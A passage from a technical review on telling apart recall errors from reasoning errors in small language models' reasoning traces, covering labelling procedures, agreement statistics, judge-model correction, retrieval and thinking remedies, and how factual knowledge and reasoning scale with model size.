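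The researchers suggest that the model defaults to "false" when uncertainty builds up over a long chain. The same mismatch appeared in 51 to 57 of 900 attempts at each of the three temperatures tested, so it was not just chance. In another set of 300 problems, making the model look up every step in the operation's table reduced the errors from 34 to none.

Rao and colleagues call these traces faithful because the reasoning in them is correct, but they are unfaithful under the definition used here because the written steps didn't determine the answer. A labeller would probably record a reasoning error at the end, although the model had already computed the right value. It is better to count these mismatches separately, and a program can often find them by comparing the last computed value with the declared answer. They may be rare in small models, since Xin found few answers that contradicted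 the last step, but that evidence comes from one kind of puzzle.

### Right answers from faulty steps

A correct answer doesn't show that the steps were sound either. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (Advani, 2026) studied 10,734 traces from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The questions covered school mathematics, science and combining facts from Wikipedia. Judge models gave each step 1 point if it was correct, 0.5 if it was partly flawed and 0 if it was wrong. A trace counted as flawed if its average score was below 0.8.

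| Questions | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 45.8% | 47.0% | 61.4% |
| Mathematics | 44.3% | 59.2% | 62.7% |
| Combined facts | 60.5% | 59.4% | 83.8% |
| Average | 50.2% | 55.2% | 69.3% |

The table's figures for the share of correct answers with flawed traces are probably too high. According to the paper's appendix, the judge had to decide whether a reference text fully supported each step, so a true fact that wasn't in the text or a valid alternative method could count as a flaw. Whether a trace counts as flawed also depends on its length, since one wrong step makes a four-step trace flawed (0.75) but not a five-step one (0.8). The appendix names different judge models from the main text, so it is unclear exactly how Advani produced the scores.

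Advani reports that retrieval, which adds relevant text to the prompt, improved the step scores by 0.23 to 0.43 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.51 to 0.93 on the combined-fact questions, but had almost no effect in science. The system was given the supporting sentences for the combined-fact questions and the reference solution's steps for mathematics, so it didn't have to search for anything. The solution steps also supply a plan as well as facts. If the judge used the same text as its reference, a model could also raise its score by repeating that text. This result is therefore weak evidence that missing facts caused the flaws. Asking the models to check or criticise their own reasoning usually lowered the scores.

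Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, had people examine correct answers from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained only on whether its final answers were right. They sorted the faults they found into six types:

| Fault | Count |
|---|---|
| Applies an operation without checking that it is allowed | 34 |
| Reaches the right number by coincidence | 22 |
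| Generalises from a few cases | 21 |
| Jumps to the right result without deriving it | 21 |
| Relies on an unproven assumption that happens to hold | 18 |
| Makes an error that doesn't affect the answer | 15 |

Several of these are gaps in a proof rather than false statements, so a stricter or looser definition of "flawed" would change the total a lot. The unexplained jumps matter most for faithfulness. When the model had to answer those problems without writing out steps, the correct answer was among its 64 most likely candidates 83% of the time, compared with 63% for problems with other faults. Mang and colleagues suggest that the model had memorised some of the answers during training. This is weak evidence of memorisation for any one problem, but the difference between the two rates suggests that some answers didn't come from the written steps.

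### How studying only wrong answers biases the count

Most error studies cover only traces that end in a wrong answer, so they miss errors in traces that still reach the right one. Some kinds of error are more likely than others to leave the answer correct.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about which of two people was born first. In 200 traces it gives one false birth year, and in another 200 it has the right years but compares them wrongly. If a quarter of the false years change the order, they produce 50 wrong answers, while the wrong comparisons produce 200. Someone who reads only the traces with wrong answers will find that 20% of the errors are recall errors, although the true share is 50%. If the questions had asked for the difference between the birth years, every false year would have changed the answer and this share would have been correct.

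The bias can also go in the opposite direction. A model that has memorised some exam answers can get those questions right despite a faulty derivation, so a study of only wrong answers will miss some reasoning errors.

A labeller should read a random sample of traces with correct answers as well as those with wrong ones, and report how often each type of error appears in each group. If 60% of the traces with wrong answers and 55% of those with correct answers contain a false fact, false facts probably explain few of the failures. If the figures are 60% and 5%, false facts are a much more likely cause, though the questions the model gets wrong may also be the ones that involve harder facts.

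## Combining the tests into a verdict and a remedy

No single test is enough to diagnose an error, but together the tests are enough in most cases. An evaluator can save work by starting with the easiest test to run and using the others only where they could change the diagnosis.

### A procedure in order of cost

The procedure starts from questions that the model rarely or never gets right and whose reference answers someone has checked.

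1. **Label the trace.** Two people independently find the load-bearing errors and record whether they are recall errors, reasoning errors or both.
2. **Ask for the facts.** Ask separately for each fact that the trace misstated or left out.
3. **Supply the facts.** Put all the needed facts in the prompt and run the question 16 times, with irrelevant facts as a control. The answer counts as repaired if more than half of the runs are right with the needed facts but not with the irrelevant ones.
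4. **Check dependence on the trace.** If a reasoning error is still the main suspect, alter that step and see whether the answer follows. If it is the last step, cut the trace before it instead and count how often the same mistake returns.

The last check matters less for recall errors. If supplying a birth year corrects the answer, that is fairly good evidence that the answer depended on the year, whether or not the model used the year it wrote in its steps.

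The table gives the verdict for each pattern of results. The last column shows counts for 100 wrong answers from a hypothetical 4-billion-parameter model. All the counts are invented for illustration.

| Label | Result with the facts supplied | Verdict | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall error | Repaired | Recall error | 41 |
| Recall error | Still wrong: uses the facts but reasons badly | Both | 9 |
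| Recall error | Still wrong: ignores or misquotes the facts | Undetermined | 7 |
| Reasoning error | Still wrong, and the answer depends on the bad step | Reasoning error | 22 |
| Reasoning error | Still wrong, but the answer doesn't depend on the bad step | Undetermined | 3 |
| Reasoning error | Repaired, and a second reading finds an omitted fact | Recall error | 2 |
| Reasoning error | Repaired, but a second reading finds no omission | Undetermined | 2 |
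| Both | Repaired | Recall error | 3 |
| Both | Still wrong: makes the same bad inference | Both | 9 |
| Both | Still wrong in some other way | Undetermined | 2 |

The totals are 46 recall errors, 22 reasoning errors, 18 mixed cases and 14 undetermined ones. The separate fact questions then divide the 46 recall errors. Suppose the model gives the missing fact when asked in 16 cases and never gives it in the other 30. The 16 are access failures, and the other 30 are probably storage failures.

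Leaving a case undetermined is better than forcing a choice. *CARE* (2026) describes a system for improving customer-service models that labels a failure "multi-cause or unknown" when it can't isolate the cause by changing one thing at a time. Without this label, the system might train the model to work around a broken tool.

### When the tests disagree

Some disagreements between tests are only apparent. If a trace gives a false birth year but the model gives the right one when asked separately, the error is an access failure. If a trace labelled as a recall error stays wrong when the facts are supplied, the new traces usually show why. In one of Pandey's examples, a 3-billion-parameter model was given a passage naming the composer of *The Phantom of the Opera*, but replied that it couldn't determine who wrote the music. That failure doesn't show whether the model had stored the name.

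When a label and a successful intervention really conflict, the intervention should usually count for more. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a label based on a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that only accompanies it. They propose changing only the suspected cause, letting the model continue, and comparing the result with a continuation from the unedited record. They write about agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps, and an agent's exact situation can be hard to restore. Their standard is much easier to meet for a trace without tools, because the trace is just text.

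*CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible for a failure if at least one of several replacements leads to success, but a replacement can also succeed by luck. The unedited trace therefore needs the same number of attempts for comparison, as with hints.

### How certain the share is

Recall errors alone explain 46 of the 100 wrong answers in the example. The 95% confidence interval is 37% to 56% (by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions). The interval accounts only for chance in sampling the questions and assumes every verdict is right.

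The way a study counts mixed and undetermined cases can matter even more:

| Counting rule | Share of recall errors |
|---|---|
| Recall errors alone, out of all 100 | 46% |
| Each mixed case counts as half a recall error | 55% |
| Each mixed case counts as a recall error | 64% |
| Mixed and undetermined cases left out | 68% |
| Mixed cases count as recall errors, undetermined ones left out | 74% |

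The same 100 answers could therefore support a headline of "less than half" or "about three quarters".

The labels themselves are also uncertain. Suppose the two labellers gave these labels before discussing their disagreements:

| | B: recall | B: reasoning | B: both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A: recall** | 48 | 5 | 3 | 56 |
| **A: reasoning** | 6 | 22 | 2 | 30 |
| **A: both** | 4 | 3 | 7 | 14 |
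| **Total** | 58 | 30 | 12 | 100 |

They agree on 77 traces, but some of that agreement could be chance. If each assigned labels at random at their own rates, they would both choose "recall" in 0.56 × 0.58 = 32% of cases, "reasoning" in 9% and "both" in 2%, or 43% in total. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining agreement they achieved:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.77 − 0.43) / (1 − 0.43) = 0.60.

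Kappa uses the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, and it can be low even when raw agreement is high. If there were only two labels and both labellers chose "recall" for 85% of the traces, 77% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.10. A study should report both kappa and raw agreement.

### Correcting for a judge model's mistakes

Suppose a judge model labels 1,000 wrong answers and calls 65% of them recall errors. To interpret this figure, we need two rates from a sample that people have also labelled. *Sensitivity* is the share of true recall errors that the judge labels as recall errors, and *specificity* is the share of other errors that it does not label as recall errors.

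Say the sensitivity is 80% and the specificity 70%. If 70 of every 100 errors are really recall errors, the judge finds 56 of them. It also mislabels 9 of the other 30, which makes 65. So an observed share of 65% implies a true share of 70%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the general formula, which goes back to Rogan and Gladen in 1978:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

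Here, that is (0.65 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.70.

The correction is small here, but it can matter a lot when comparing models. If recall errors made up 80% of a small model's failures and 40% of a large one's, this judge would report 70% and 50%, a gap of 20 points instead of 40.

The sensitivity and specificity are estimates, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for their uncertainty. An interval based only on the 1,000 judged answers would be 62–68%, which doesn't include the corrected share. If the two rates are estimated from 50 hand-labelled recall errors and 50 hand-labelled others, the paper's formula gives 53–91%. With 500 of each, it gives 62–78%. Labelling more traces by hand therefore narrows the interval much more than having the judge label thousands more.

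The formula is unreliable if the judge is barely better than chance, because the denominator is then close to zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also points out that using the same rates for several models assumes that the judge is equally accurate on all of them. This assumption is risky when comparing models of different sizes. Suppose 70% of the errors are recall errors in both a small and a large model, but the large model's false facts sound more plausible, so the judge catches only 70% of them. Correcting with the small model's rates would give 56% for the large model, a false difference of 14 points between the two models.

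### What a published diagnosis should report

Under Pakhomov and Nijkamp's standard, researchers can either test each claimed cause with an intervention or validate their labelling method against interventions on a representative sample. The second option makes large studies practical, because researchers can run the full procedure on a few hundred failures and use the results to calibrate a judge that labels the rest.

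The report should describe how the questions were chosen, because a high share of recall errors may only show that the questions needed many obscure facts. The same problem arises in a benchmark of attacks on agents, where responses from outside services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks. Since 84.6% of the labelled tasks delivered the attack that way, the high share doesn't show that such responses are especially dangerous.

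For others to be able to check a diagnosis, it should include:

- the model's exact version and size, the prompt, the token limit and the number of attempts per question;
- how the researchers chose the questions, and how many they removed because of faulty answers;
- the definition of each error type, including the treatment of arithmetic, omitted facts and misread prompts;
- the number of cases with each pattern of results, including mixed and undetermined ones;
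- raw agreement and kappa from before any discussion, separately for the location and type of error;
- for a judge model, its prompt, whether it saw the reference answer, and the counts behind its sensitivity and specificity;
- the exact facts supplied, the controls, and the numbers of answers repaired and spoiled;
- the traces and their labels, fixed before anyone sees the results of the interventions.

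*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) is a good example of how to report a judge's accuracy. It used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. The model correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and anyone can redo the correction from those counts.

### Retrieval for storage failures

A fact that isn't in the model has to come from elsewhere, usually from a search that adds text to the prompt, but small models often fail to use that text. When Pandey gave a 7-billion-parameter model passages containing the answers to questions it had failed on its own, it answered only 14.6% of them correctly, or about 21% when wordy and partial answers counted. The model may be able to do better, because Pandey used a compressed version and chose passages only by whether they contained the answer's words. Ordinary search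 results also made the model get many questions wrong that it had answered correctly without them, and its overall accuracy fell by about 3 points. It therefore makes sense to search only for facts that the model is unlikely to know.

Training can teach a small model to use retrieved text. In *Knowledge-Augmented Reasoning Distillation for Small Language Models in Knowledge-Intensive Tasks*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2023) gave small models retrieved text and trained them to reproduce a large model's explanations. Distillation means training a small model on a large one's output. Their 250-million-parameter model beat ordinarily fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter models on medical exam questions and on StrategyQA, a set of questions that need several facts.

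In a follow-up paper, *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025) taught small Qwen2.5 models to search Wikipedia and run code while solving a problem. The table compares these agents with models trained on written solutions, with and without retrieved passages. HotpotQA questions need two facts from Wikipedia, and MATH contains competition mathematics problems.

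| Model size | HotpotQA: solutions only | With passages | Agent | MATH: solutions only | With passages | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 13.2% | 29.2% | 34.6% | 28.6% | 28.0% | 30.4% |
| 1.5 billion | 23.8% | 37.6% | 43.0% | 46.4% | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| 3 billion | 26.8% | 40.6% | 48.4% | 61.8% | 59.6% | 54.0% |
| 7 billion | 31.0% | 42.8% | 51.2% | 72.6% | 68.0% | 62.2% |

Adding passages raised scores by 12 to 16 points on HotpotQA and mostly lowered them in mathematics, as expected if missing facts were a major limit only on HotpotQA. On MuSiQue, which has longer chains, passages raised or lowered scores by at most 2.4 points, while the agents gained 6 to 11 points. An agent can use one answer to search for the next, which probably explains much of the difference. Even so, the 7-billion-parameter agent answered only 19.6% of the questions correctly. Kang and colleagues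 acknowledge that their method doesn't directly improve the models' core reasoning.

### Longer thinking for access failures

A model that already stores a fact may only need more thinking tokens to recall it. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, compared reasoning models' answers to trivia questions with and without thinking. Thinking raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 41.4% to 55.1%, but a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score only from 11.8% to 12.7%. The smaller model may have stored too few of the facts. The larger gain may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers turned thinking off by forcing an empty thinking section, which is unusual for a model trained to think.

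Better prompting helped much less. Adding "think step-by-step" raised the larger model's score by another 1.0 point and the smaller one's by 0.1. Reinforcement learning on trivia questions worked better, raising a 20-billion-parameter model's score from 60.1% to 70.0%, but Ma and Hewitt didn't try it on a small model.

Written steps are an unreliable remedy for small models without special training. Calderon and colleagues found that written steps made Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters more likely to get a fact right at least once in eight attempts, but less likely to get it right consistently. More thinking isn't always better either, since in *Thinking to Recall* the benefit of repeating "Let me think." shrank beyond about 2,000 tokens.

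### Training and checking for reasoning errors

The KRUX results suggest that training on worked solutions can reduce reasoning errors. Telling a small model to check its own work is less promising, because in Advani's study this usually lowered the quality of the steps.

An outside check works better. Kang and colleagues had their agents propose eight actions at each step, discarded those whose code failed to run, and chose the most common result. On MATH, this raised the 3-billion-parameter agent's score from 54.4% to 60.2%. Some of the gain probably came from voting rather than checking. When they used voting with models that had no tools, it helped in mathematics but hardly at all on factual questions, where the right answer may not be among the candidates.

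Software feedback also helps mainly with errors the software can detect, and a wrong comparison of two birth years, for example, produces no error message. Jin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, let Qwen3.5-9B see error messages and try again on a version of HotpotQA that requires searching. This repaired 24.2% of the failures that had produced a visible error, but only 1.5% of the others.

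### What a successful repair proves

A successful repair is evidence about the diagnosis only if it works more often for one kind of error than for the other. The table starts from an even chance that a failure is a recall error and uses Bayes' rule to update that probability on new evidence. The repair rates are invented, although the 15% for retrieved passages is close to Pandey's result.

| Repair | Recall errors repaired | Reasoning errors repaired | Chance of a recall error if it works | Chance if it fails |
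|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short list of needed facts | 70% | 15% | 82% | 26% |
| Retrieved passage | 15% | 3% | 83% | 47% |
| Longer thinking | 30% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Stronger model | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |

If a retrieved passage corrects the model's answer, that is good evidence of a recall error, but a failure to correct it is almost no evidence either way, because small models often fail to use the passage. Longer thinking can repair either kind of error. *Thinking to Recall* found no sign that longer thinking helped more on complex questions than on simple ones, so an answer that improves with thinking didn't necessarily contain a reasoning error.

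Jin and colleagues provide the largest test of whether a diagnosis predicts the right repair. They labelled each failure before seeing the results of any repair, then tried several repairs on the same task. Switching to a stronger model improved the failures they attributed to the model's capability by 65 percentage points more than the other repairs did on average. But this category includes both missing knowledge and faulty reasoning, so the result doesn't help separate the two.

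A repair can also work for an unexpected reason. On a reading test, an 18-word instruction raised Qwen3.5-9B's score by 66 points, but 96% of the model's original responses already contained the right answer. The instruction had mainly made its answers short enough for the automatic grader, rather than improving its ability.

Changes in the mix of errors can mislead too. Advani reports that when models were given relevant text, calculation errors fell from 60.3% to 52.7% of all flaws, while invented information rose from 25.2% to 29.7% and invalid inferences from 14.3% to 17.6%. But when one share falls, the others' combined share has to rise. If the number of calculation errors had dropped by about a quarter and nothing else had changed, the other two shares would still have risen to about 30% and 17%. Counting errors per answer avoids this problem.

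In 59.7% of Jin and colleagues' comparisons, no single repair they tried worked. Some of those failures may have had more than one cause. For a small model with a "both" verdict, neither supplying the missing facts nor training its reasoning should be enough alone, but doing both should often work. Trying both is a good way to check the verdict.

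## Whether smaller models fail mainly on facts

People often say that small models reason fairly well but don't know enough. If that were generally true, an evaluator could add retrieval and skip much of the diagnosis.

The precise claim is that factual recall falls faster than reasoning as models shrink, so recall errors make up a larger share of the failures on questions that need outside facts. This is weaker than saying that small models fail *mainly* on facts, because recall errors could rise from 20% to 40% of failures and still be a minority.

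### How small gaps add up

Gaps in knowledge matter more when a question needs several facts. If a model recalls each fact correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all four facts in the opera question right 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time. At 80% per fact, this falls to 41%, and at 70%, to 24%.

Inference errors add up in the same way, so the mix of facts and inferences in a question matters as much as the model does. The table compares two hypothetical models and assumes that any error makes the final answer wrong. The large model gets each fact and each inference right 98% of the time. The small model gets 80% of facts and 90% of inferences right, so it trails the large one by more in recall than in reasoning.

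| Question | Model | Wrong answers | Wrong answers with a recall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four facts, one inference | Large | 10% | 81% |
| Four facts, one inference | Small | 63% | 94% |
| One fact, four inferences | Large | 10% | 21% |
| One fact, four inferences | Small | 48% | 42% |

Recall errors appear in a larger share of the small model's failures than the large model's on both kinds of question, as the claim predicts. But most of the small model's failures still come from reasoning alone when a question needs one fact and four inferences, and even the large model fails mainly on facts when a question needs four facts and one inference. A study can therefore find that small models fail mainly on facts or mainly on reasoning, depending on which questions it uses.

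### Why facts should need more room

The usual explanation is that a model has to store facts one by one but can reuse a procedure. The rule that the earlier birth year belongs to the older person works for any two people, whereas knowing Mozart's birth year doesn't help with Beethoven's. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026) estimates that if an institution's founding year could be any of about 500 years, storing it takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits, and that better training can't reduce this.

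In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many bits of knowledge a model can store. They trained models from scratch on invented biographies, so they knew exactly how much information the text contained. With enough training, models of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, a 7-billion-parameter model can store 14 billion bits, which they estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined.

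The number of people a model could store depends on how many bits each biography takes. A birth date has 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possible values, which takes 16 bits. The birth city (200 options), university (300), major (100), employer (263) and pronoun (2) take nearly 32 more. The working city adds no bits because it follows from the employer. Allowing a couple of bits for the name, each person needs about 50 bits, so at 2 bits per parameter, a 1-billion-parameter model could store 2 billion / 50 = 40 million people.

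That is the best case. The table repeats the calculation for less favourable conditions that Allen-Zhu and Li tested.

| Training | Bits per parameter | People in a 1-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 | 40 million |
| The same, then compressed to 4 bits of memory per parameter | 0.7 | 14 million |
| Each fact seen 100 times | 1 | 20 million |
| Each fact seen 100 times, mixed with seven times as much useless text | 0.05 | 1 million |

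Later estimates of the maximum are similar or somewhat higher. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) found about 3.6 bits per parameter in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found at least 2 bits per parameter in a small set of parameters added to Qwen2.5-1.5B. Both used random sequences, so they measured memorisation in general rather than recall of facts a model can use to answer questions.

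Limited capacity can't fully explain why 85% of WikiProfile's facts were missing from Gemma3-1B. English Wikipedia makes up less than a quarter of the words in Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate, so its share of the 14 billion bits would be about 3 billion. A 1-billion-parameter model could in principle hold more than half of that. More likely, most of these facts appeared too rarely in the training data, among too much other text. A small model could therefore store considerably more facts about one subject if its training concentrated on that subject.

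The other half of the explanation, that reasoning needs few parameters, also has some support. In another part of the *Physics of Language Models* series, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a model of about 100 million parameters on artificial school mathematics problems. It solved 99% of new problems of the same kind and could also solve problems that needed more steps than any in its training. Because it trained only on these problems, the result shows that a very small model can learn to reason this way, but not that small general-purpose models usually do.

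### Factual scores follow size more closely

Li tested the explanation on 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, with 1,400 factual questions of varying obscurity. Each tenfold increase in size raised scores by about 16 percentage points, so halving a model's size would lower its score by about 5. Li then compared these results with published scores on other tests.

| Test | Models | Variation in scores explained by size | Gain per month at the same size |
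|---|---|---|---|
| Li's factual questions | 93 | 91% | 0.09 points |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 90% | 0.03 points |
| MMLU | 30 | 71% | 0.58 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 69% | 0.82 points |
| GPQA Diamond (the hardest part of GPQA) | 30 | 52% | 1.99 points |

Newer models score much higher than older ones of the same size on graduate-level science questions, but they know hardly any more facts. If this continues, small models will keep getting better at reasoning while their knowledge stays about the same, and recall errors will make up a larger share of their failures. The claim that smaller models fail mainly on facts should then fit a small model from 2026 better than one from 2023.

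Some of the close fit between size and factual scores comes from how Li chose the questions. Li sorted them by which of six models, from small to very large, could answer them, and dropped those that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong, which favours questions on which size matters. This selection doesn't explain the lack of improvement over time, and SimpleQA shows the same pattern without it, but only for ten models. The rise on GPQA may also come partly from training aimed at that kind of exam, and KRUX showed that GPQA needs facts as well as reasoning.

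The effect of model size also depends on how obscure the facts are. Li divided the questions into seven levels, from easiest to hardest. A tenfold increase in size added 7 points on the easiest level, 30 on the fourth and only 2 on the hardest. Very famous facts, which nearly every model knows, and facts that hardly any model knows are therefore poor tests of the claim. Models can also lack details about famous subjects. For the most prominent places and institutions, they gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47%.

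"Size" is ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. In Li's data, these models' factual scores followed the total number of parameters more closely than the number in use. A model that needs little compute because it uses only 3 billion parameters at a time may recall as many facts as a far larger one, so a comparison should give both numbers.

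### Closed-book scores

*KoSimpleQA* (Ko, Chae and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for several families of open models on the original English SimpleQA. The models had to answer from memory.

| Family | 0.6–1 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion | 12–14 billion | 27–32 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1.9% | 4.2% | – | 5.5% | 9.5% | – |
| Qwen 3 | 1.0% | 3.1% | 4.0% | 5.2% | 5.7% | – |
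| Llama 3.1 | – | – | 1.7% | – | – | 12.9% |

Scores rise with size in every family. They are low overall because the questions are meant to be hard even for leading models, so a 4-billion-parameter model that gets 4% here may still know most of the facts an ordinary application needs. Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer 89% of the questions, so its score reflects caution as well as missing knowledge. These models date from 2024 and 2025, but Li's results suggest that newer ones of the same sizes won't do much better from memory.

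The same study shows how much training data can matter. On 938 questions about Korean culture, asked in Korean, Kanana 1.5, a 2.1-billion-parameter model from a Korean developer, got 14.6% right, while the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 got 10.5%. On the English questions, Kanana got 1.7% and Qwen got 5.7%. Within a family, larger models still usually did better on the Korean questions, so size matters too. But a small model trained for a particular subject may have few gaps in its knowledge of that subject, so size alone is a poor guide to how often it will make recall errors there.

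### Separating knowledge from reasoning by removing the steps

In *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Yang, Gao and Wu (2026) tried to compare knowledge and reasoning directly. They had 15 models answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU, first immediately and then with written steps. They treated accuracy without steps as a measure of knowledge, and the change in accuracy with steps as a measure of reasoning.

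From Qwen 1.5B to Qwen 32B, accuracy without written steps rose by 25.6 points, from 53.9% to 79.5%. The effect of writing steps improved by only 5.4 points, from lowering accuracy by 3.9 points to raising it by 1.5. These figures support the researchers' claim in the abstract that size improves knowledge more than reasoning, though the researchers state the opposite in their conclusion.

Comparing accuracy with and without written steps is too crude to show whether smaller models fail mainly on facts. A model can do simple reasoning without writing it down, so its accuracy without steps may partly reflect reasoning. Written steps can also help a model recall facts, so the gain from them may partly reflect recall. A model that already gets 80% right also has less room to improve. The average hides large differences between subjects. Written steps raised the accuracy of Qwen 1.5B by 22.3 points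 in mathematics and lowered it by 12.4 points in political science.

Yang and colleagues also found that writing out steps often led small models to switch away from a correct answer, which they call overthinking. Guessing could explain much of this. A model that guesses evenly among four options when it doesn't know the answer will sometimes be right by luck, and a second independent guess would then be wrong three times out of four. The last column below applies this assumption to their accuracy figures.

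| Model | Accuracy without steps | Correct answers lost when writing steps | Loss expected from guessing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 35.1% | 52.6% | 46% |
| Llama 8B | 60.3% | 17.3% | 16% |
| Llama 70B | 81.1% | 7.2% | 6% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 53.9% | 32.8% | 21% |
| Qwen 7B | 67.8% | 11.4% | 12% |
| Qwen 32B | 79.5% | 6.8% | 6% |

For the four larger models, the observed loss is almost exactly what guessing alone would predict. Only the two smallest lose noticeably more. So written steps may do some harm in models of about 1 billion parameters, but most of what looks like worse reasoning in small models could come from not knowing the answer. This favours the claim that smaller models fail mainly on facts, although real models rarely guess evenly and the calculation can't distinguish a missing fact from a question that was too hard to work out.

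### Small models that have the facts and still fail

Small models often do poorly even when the prompt contains everything they need, which suggests that missing facts aren't their only serious problem. One example is their performance on the family-relations puzzles of up to ten steps in *Enhancing Small Language Models Reasoning through Knowledge Graph Grounding*.

| Prompt | Gemma 3 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 4B |
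|---|---|---|---|
| Story only | 7.5% | 16.1% | 13.5% |
| Story and all true family facts | 8.2% | 20.8% | 15.6% |
| Story and a relation predicted by another model | 12.6% | 20.3% | 19.8% |
| Story and the correct relation | 34.2% | 62.8% | 59.2% |

Listing the facts raised accuracy by less than 5 points. A specialised network that received the same list got 61% right, so the facts were sufficient for most of the problems. The last row doesn't show the effect of a reasoning hint, because the prompt contained the leaked answer described earlier. The hint in the third row was actually calculated from facts that a small model had extracted, and accuracy stayed at about 20% or below.

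*Enhancing Small Language Models Reasoning through Knowledge Graph Grounding* probably understates how well small models reason. The prompt allowed only a short answer in a fixed format, so the models couldn't write out steps. It also included a warning that the facts might be false, even when they were true. Gemma 3 1B answered wrongly about two thirds of the time even when the prompt contained the correct answer, which suggests it had trouble with the instructions rather than with family relations.

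Chained mathematics problems are a fairer test, because the models can show their work. Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, joined pairs of school mathematics problems so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. If a model solves a share *S₁* of the first problems and *S₂* of the second ones on their own, it should solve about *S₁* × *S₂* of the pairs. The reasoning gap is the difference between its actual score on the pairs and this figure:

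Δ = *S*(pairs) − *S₁* × *S₂*.

A model that solves 90% of each set should solve 81% of the pairs. If it solves only 60%, the gap is −21 points.

The researchers compared a cheaper and a more expensive model in each of four families. The cheaper models did about as well or slightly worse on single problems, but their gaps were 2 to 12 times as large. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved more than 80% of a set of competition problems but fewer than 60% of the chained school problems. Missing facts can't explain this, since the problems need little outside knowledge.

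Part of the gap comes from misreading, as defined here, rather than from faulty reasoning. Some models got the first problem wrong only because the prompt also contained a second one, and they often overlooked words such as "each" or "per month". Others solved the first problem and then made a mistake in the second.

Training may matter as much as size. Instruction tuning raised the smaller models' scores on single problems much more than on pairs. When Hosseini and colleagues trained Gemma 2 27B on single school problems for too long, its score on single problems kept rising while its score on pairs fell, so a large gap can appear in a model of that size too.

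Larger and newer models still have trouble combining steps. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) tested models on mathematics problems and on the separate steps of each. Each model could solve the steps but not the whole problem in 33–48% of the groups of related problems, even when given an outline of the solution and the answers to the steps. This was the most common type of failure for every model, including Llama-3.3-70B and the much larger DeepSeek-V3.1. A small model that fails this way may therefore not be failing because of its size.

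### Whether reasoning has a minimum size

Reasoning improves with model size, as *Examining the Emergence of Deductive Reasoning in Generative Language Models* (2023) found in 16 models ranging from 117 million to 175 billion parameters. The question is whether it collapses below a certain size.

Hsiao and Dutta (2025) argue in *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* that reasoning ability depends on model size. They tested 23 models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on logic problems that supply every premise. Performance on proof by cases improved sharply between 774 million and 1.1 billion parameters, and performance on proof by contradiction improved sharply between 1.5 and 1.6 billion.

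These thresholds may have more to do with age than with size. The models just below them, at 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, are both versions of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The 1.6-billion-parameter model just above the second threshold is Stable LM 2, from 2024. Five years of better training is a much more likely explanation for the second threshold than a 7% difference in size. GPT-2 also received three worked examples instead of eight, because its prompts have to be shorter. When Hsiao and Dutta fine-tuned six models with at most 355 million parameters on about 1,800 worked examples, they improved greatly on four simpler rules.

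A model's depth, the number of layers it has, may set a firmer limit. Ye and colleagues trained models of different shapes on their artificial mathematics problems. A model with 16 narrow layers solved longer problems than one with 4 wide layers and twice as many parameters, even when the models wrote out their steps. By contrast, Allen-Zhu and Li found that models store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, whatever their depth or width.

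So removing layers should harm reasoning, while narrowing them should mainly reduce what the model can store. Developers who shrink a model often do both. Two small models of the same size could therefore have different weaknesses, and the difference would not show in a study that reports only the number of parameters. It is uncertain how far the result applies to general-purpose models, because Ye and colleagues trained their models on a single type of problem.

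### Where the claim holds

The studies disagree mostly because they use different questions. Those that support the claim mainly test recall of facts, while those that contradict it provide all the necessary information in the prompt and require several steps. The weakness each kind of study finds therefore depends on what its questions can reveal. Another reason is that the studies define "knowledge" differently. Yang and colleagues use it to mean a correct answer without written steps, while Li uses it to mean a correct answer to a single factual question.

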